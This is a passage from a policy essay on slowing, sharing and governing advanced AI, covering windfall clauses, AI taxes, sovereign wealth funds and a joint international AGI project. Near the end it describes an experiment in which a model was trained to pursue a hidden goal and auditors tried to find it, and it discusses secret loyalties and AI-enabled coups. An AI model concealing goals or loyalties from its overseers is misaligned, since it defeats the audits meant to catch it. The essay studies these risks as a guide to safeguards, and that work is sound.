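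An incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't limit anyone's research. Fist and colleagues want the two governments to use their talks to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Mistrust will make this difficult. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep export controls on China while negotiating with it.

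### Would rivals cheat?

The most common objection to any slowdown is that someone will secretly carry on. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark summarises in *Import AI 468*, studies this problem using a model of two firms developing a technology. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits.

If two racing firms can observe each other well enough, they always stop eventually, but each would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. The firm that stops first is betting that its rival is rational and will soon notice. When the firms trust each other very little, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once or both race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

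A half-finished inspection system could be worse than none. A firm that gets faster news about its rival loses less by waiting to see what the rival does, so both firms may wait rather than stop. Stopping becomes safe only when detection is fast enough. This is a good reason to develop the inspection technology before a slowdown begins.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly, because when research progresses very fast, a cheater can get far ahead in the months before they catch it.

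### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker also reports that he complains Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

Supporters can reply that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models, so most start-ups would never have to follow them. Fist and colleagues also reject any new regulatory system that would probably concentrate power in a few companies. Whether a rule favors the leading companies depends on its design. Audits and risk reports cost a small company relatively more, and could stop it from reaching the frontier. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier slows the leader and gives its followers time to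 catch up.

The complaint about officials applies more strongly to Scher and colleagues' proposal, because governments would have to track chips and monitor researchers. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps only one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but for those who don't, the new government powers are the more immediate danger.

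### What would a slower pace cost?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own account a delay would lead to many deaths. Fist and colleagues answer that companies could use the same chips and staff for medicine and other applications of existing AI. That would preserve many benefits during a short slowdown, but fewer during a halt of several decades. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would also rule out any benefits that only such an AI could provide.

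Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends on how many deaths the AI could prevent and how much the delay would lower the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so a delay that lowered the extinction risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, and one that lowered it by a tenth of a point would save 8 million.

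## Can the gains and the control be shared?

Slowing AI down wouldn't change who receives the profits or who gives the AI its instructions. Proposals to share AI address this directly, but they differ widely in what would be shared. A country could receive income from AI, have access to it, or own part of the company that makes it. It could also have a say in decisions such as who may use the AI and what its developers train it to refuse.

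A country may receive income from an AI project without having any say in its decisions. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) reserves 10 per cent of the shares in an international project for countries that agree not to train the most advanced AI themselves. Half of these shares are divided equally between the countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, Kenya, with about 55 million people, would receive roughly $600 million, or $11 per person. Kenya could also rent some of the project's models. But only members have influence over decisions, so Kenya would have no say in how the project trained its AI unless it joined.

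### Promising part of a windfall

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. The rate rises with profit, as in an income tax, but the brackets are shares of world output. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes:

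| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion (up to 0.1 per cent of world output) | 0 per cent | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion (0.1 to 1 per cent) | 1 per cent | $24.12 billion |
| Last $2,320 billion (above 1 per cent) | 20 per cent | $464 billion |
| Total: $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under a tenth of its profit. The rate would rise to 50 per cent on any profit above 10 per cent of world output. At today's world output of about $110 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $110 billion of yearly profit, which is more than Anthropic's reported revenue.

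Such a promise costs a company little while success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching this profit in 2060 and would then pay the same amount every year forever. Discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, they value the promise at $649 million in 2019, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their assumptions seem to give a value closer to $1 billion, which a large company could also afford.

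The low expected cost also helps make the promise legal. American managers have to act in their company's interest, and courts judge a donation by what managers could expect when they agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that doesn't make the original grant excessive.

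Governments could tax the profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this might be better. But a company can sign a windfall clause without waiting for a political majority to support a tax. The clause could also send money to other countries, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home.

### Who would make the winner pay?

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of them. The nonprofit may benefit from this change, but it gave up its claim to everything above the cap, which would have been worth most in a windfall.

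A company could also avoid payment by moving profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can prevent some of this, but the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its promise. A court order to pay works only if the government is strong enough to enforce it, and a government whose army and tax office ran on the company's AI might not be.

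Holding a dominant country to its word would be even harder. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in a treaty. Prospectors then found gold there, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux but did not return control of the land. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

Sharing the gains is safer if it doesn't depend on the winner deciding to pay. If every leading company put some of its shares in a trust now, the trust would already own part of whichever one won. A government could still confiscate the shares, but it would have to do so openly, while a company can break a promise to pay by doing nothing.

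### Taxing AI

Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that different taxes suit different stages of automation. Governments now rely heavily on wage taxes, which would raise much less if AI did most of the work. Governments could then tax consumption. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth, so people who live on their investments would pay it too.

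A tax on AI use could work in this way. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge when a company sells the use of its model. Korinek and Lockwood would apply the tax only to consumers at first, and would leave taxes on compute and robots until later because these discourage investment. Eventually AI might produce nearly everything and use much of it for its own purposes, and taxes on human consumption would then raise too little. In that case, the best tax on AI capital in their simplest model is about 4 per cent a year, the rate at which people are usually thought to discount the future.

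They would also tax *economic rents*, which are profits beyond what was needed to attract the investment. Much of a dominant AI company's profit could be rent, and taxing that rent wouldn't discourage research. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that high profits may also be a reward for taking risks, and a tax office can't easily tell the difference.

A token tax applies only to sales, so a company would pay nothing on a model it used only for its own research. The tax would therefore miss an important part of a recursive lead and give the company another small reason to keep its best model to itself. A compute tax would cover this internal use. Revenue from a token tax also goes to the customer's country. Britain could tax the AI that replaced the Kenyan call centre in the earlier example, but Kenya would get none of the revenue.

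Some AI companies say they would accept higher taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently replaces many workers, but he gives no rates. OpenAI describes the proposals in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, they include higher taxes on capital gains at the top and taxes related to automated labour.

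### Owning part of the companies

OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. Its paper doesn't say where the money would come from. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company and suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). The model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

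Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reported. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

By the same estimate, a 5 per cent stake in these companies would pay each American about $100 a year. If only OpenAI took part and was worth $1 trillion, the payment would be about $7. Even these sums may be too high, because large American technology companies rarely pay annual dividends near 5 per cent of their market value. The fund might have to sell shares to pay people.

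The proposals also differ in how much control the public would get. The US government got no board seats when it took nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). Under Sanders' bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions it thought would harm Americans. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would give the public far more influence, but anyone who gained control of the commission could influence every large AI company at once.

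A government that owns shares in an AI company also has a financial reason to regulate it less, because blocking the release of an unsafe model would lower the value of those shares. The Trump administration has already taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

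In June, CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The new Democratic majority would probably still need Trump's signature to enact it. Neither the bill nor OpenAI's fund would pay anything to people in other countries.

### Guaranteed access and shared compute

A guarantee of access has to specify which models it covers, how much people may use them and how soon they get them. A delay of a few months matters much more when AI is improving quickly. Developers may also want to restrict access for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

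Computing power inside a country's borders is harder for a foreign supplier to take away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A country with its own data centre could at least keep running open models if the leader cut it off, though it would still need new chips eventually.

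Some governments outside the United States and China are already paying for compute. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes India's programme to give domestic developers publicly funded compute. In return, the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. The European Union is raising money for its own large AI data centres.

African governments proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. It would be less than a tenth of what four American technology companies plan to invest in 2026. A shared fund would let several countries build a data centre that none of them could afford on its own, but they would have to agree on where to put it and who could use it first.

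### Building AI together

CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows one way to share a large research project. Its member countries pay according to their income, each has one vote, and the laboratory publishes its results. This works well for particle physics, but publishing how to build superintelligence would also help countries that hadn't agreed to any safety rules.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests a more commercial model. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Countries invested in it and received votes in proportion to their shares. The United States began with 61 per cent, but accepted less influence when a permanent agreement replaced the interim one in 1973. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik. Forethought doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly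 a better model than CERN, or even that a joint AI project is a good idea.

Its draft treaty names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The main terms are:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ownership | 52 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for the other founders, 10 per cent for countries in good standing, and 23 per cent for other investors |
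| Ordinary decisions | A simple majority of votes, weighted by shares |
| Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it follows | Two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders |
| Data centres | Half in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches available to every founder's leaders |
| Model weights | Encrypted and divided among the founders, two-thirds of whom must agree to unlock them |
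| Training outside the project | No run above 10²⁷ calculations without the project's permission |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone and block any major one. To pass a major decision, it would need the support of at least five other founders, as well as votes from other countries. The need for other countries' votes might disappear, because companies can buy shares but don't get votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States alone would have more than two-thirds of the votes.

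Forethought proposes giving the United States this much power because the country probably wouldn't join otherwise. In return for accepting some limits, the United States would split the costs with other members, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other democracies could strengthen their position by forming a coalition before negotiating. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold ASML's machines. Forethought admits such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think another country's AGI could leave them powerless.

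The project would invite China to join, but not as a founder. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, wouldn't be a founder either, to make the project easier for China to accept. Countries that refused to follow the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The plan would share control among a few rich countries and offer most others money and access in exchange for staying out of the race.

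#### A project that is too powerful

A joint project could create the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. If members banned competing projects, nobody else would have AI good enough to check what the project was doing, and anyone who took it over would have no serious rival. Several competing companies under strict regulation would be harder to supervise, but it would also be harder for anyone to take control of them all.

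Concentration of power is one of Forethought's main worries, but it expects a coalition to be safer than a single country because each member wants protection from the others. The kill switches and divided weights are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they might not work in a crisis. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so dividing them protects a stored model better than one in use. American soldiers could also occupy the data centres on American soil and disconnect the switches. The other founders would still have half the computing power, which may protect them better than the encryption.

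### Keeping a small group from taking control

Rules between countries don't stop one country's leaders from using AI against their own citizens. One safeguard is to train AI to refuse illegal orders. Amodei also wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. But an illegal order can look legal. The Soviet hardliners of 1991 claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that his vice-president was lawfully taking over. An AI system would need a way to determine whose word to accept when officials disagreed about who was in charge.

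Dividing authority reduces the need to trust any one person. A company could require a security officer, an outside director and a government inspector to approve any change to its model's instructions on loyalty. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of approving an illegal change, all three would approve it less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the chief executive chose all three, they might all approve it. The same risk exists in a government where the president can dismiss everyone who must approve an order.

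Auditors could also look for secret loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This suggests that auditors need to work inside the company. Real audits may be harder than the experiment, because the teams knew there was something to find and a plotter would probably try to remove the evidence from the training data.

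Finally, courts, legislatures and auditors need good AI too. If only the executive branch had the best model, it could produce thousands of pages of legal argument and hide an abuse among millions of records, while a parliamentary committee had only older tools to examine them. The committee would need access as soon as the executive had it. This would give more people the chance to leak or misuse the model, so oversight bodies might get a version limited to legal analysis and searching records. Someone other than the executive would have to check that nobody had weakened that version.

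### Promises before anyone knows who will win

Agreements are easier to reach while each side could still lose. Suppose two political parties are deciding whether to limit what the next government may do with AI. Unchecked power is worth 100 to the party that wins it and nothing to the other, while limits are worth 60 to each. If the parties have an even chance of winning, each can expect an average of 50 without limits, so both accept limits. Once one party has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 70 without limits, so it does better by refusing them.

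Windfall clauses also get more expensive to sign as the windfall gets closer. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of reaching the same profit within ten years, the promise that cost it roughly $1 billion in 2019 would cost more than $400 billion, and its shareholders would probably object.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements to share power are possible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes very fast. Davidson told Gultasli that democracies should have an agreement with China ready before they need to pause AI development, because negotiations take a long time. He thinks China might accept an agreement that gave it a larger role, since it isn't in the strongest position. AI could help governments find terms within a day that both sides liked, but China would have to trust the AI, which the side in the lead would probably have built.

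An early promise is more likely to last if the parties start carrying it out at once. Companies could transfer shares now, and countries could build data centres on one another's territory before anyone has a decisive lead. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to make small payments before they earn a full windfall, partly to test whether the arrangement works. A country can also keep something the leader will still need, such as the spare parts and engineers for the leader's chipmaking machines, though this protects the country only until the leader learns to replace them.

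It is already fairly clear that the United States is ahead of other countries, which is why Forethought proposes giving it a 52 per cent share. But American politicians don't know which party will be in power when AI could make a coup possible, so they may find it easier to agree on limits at home than to agree with China on how to share control.
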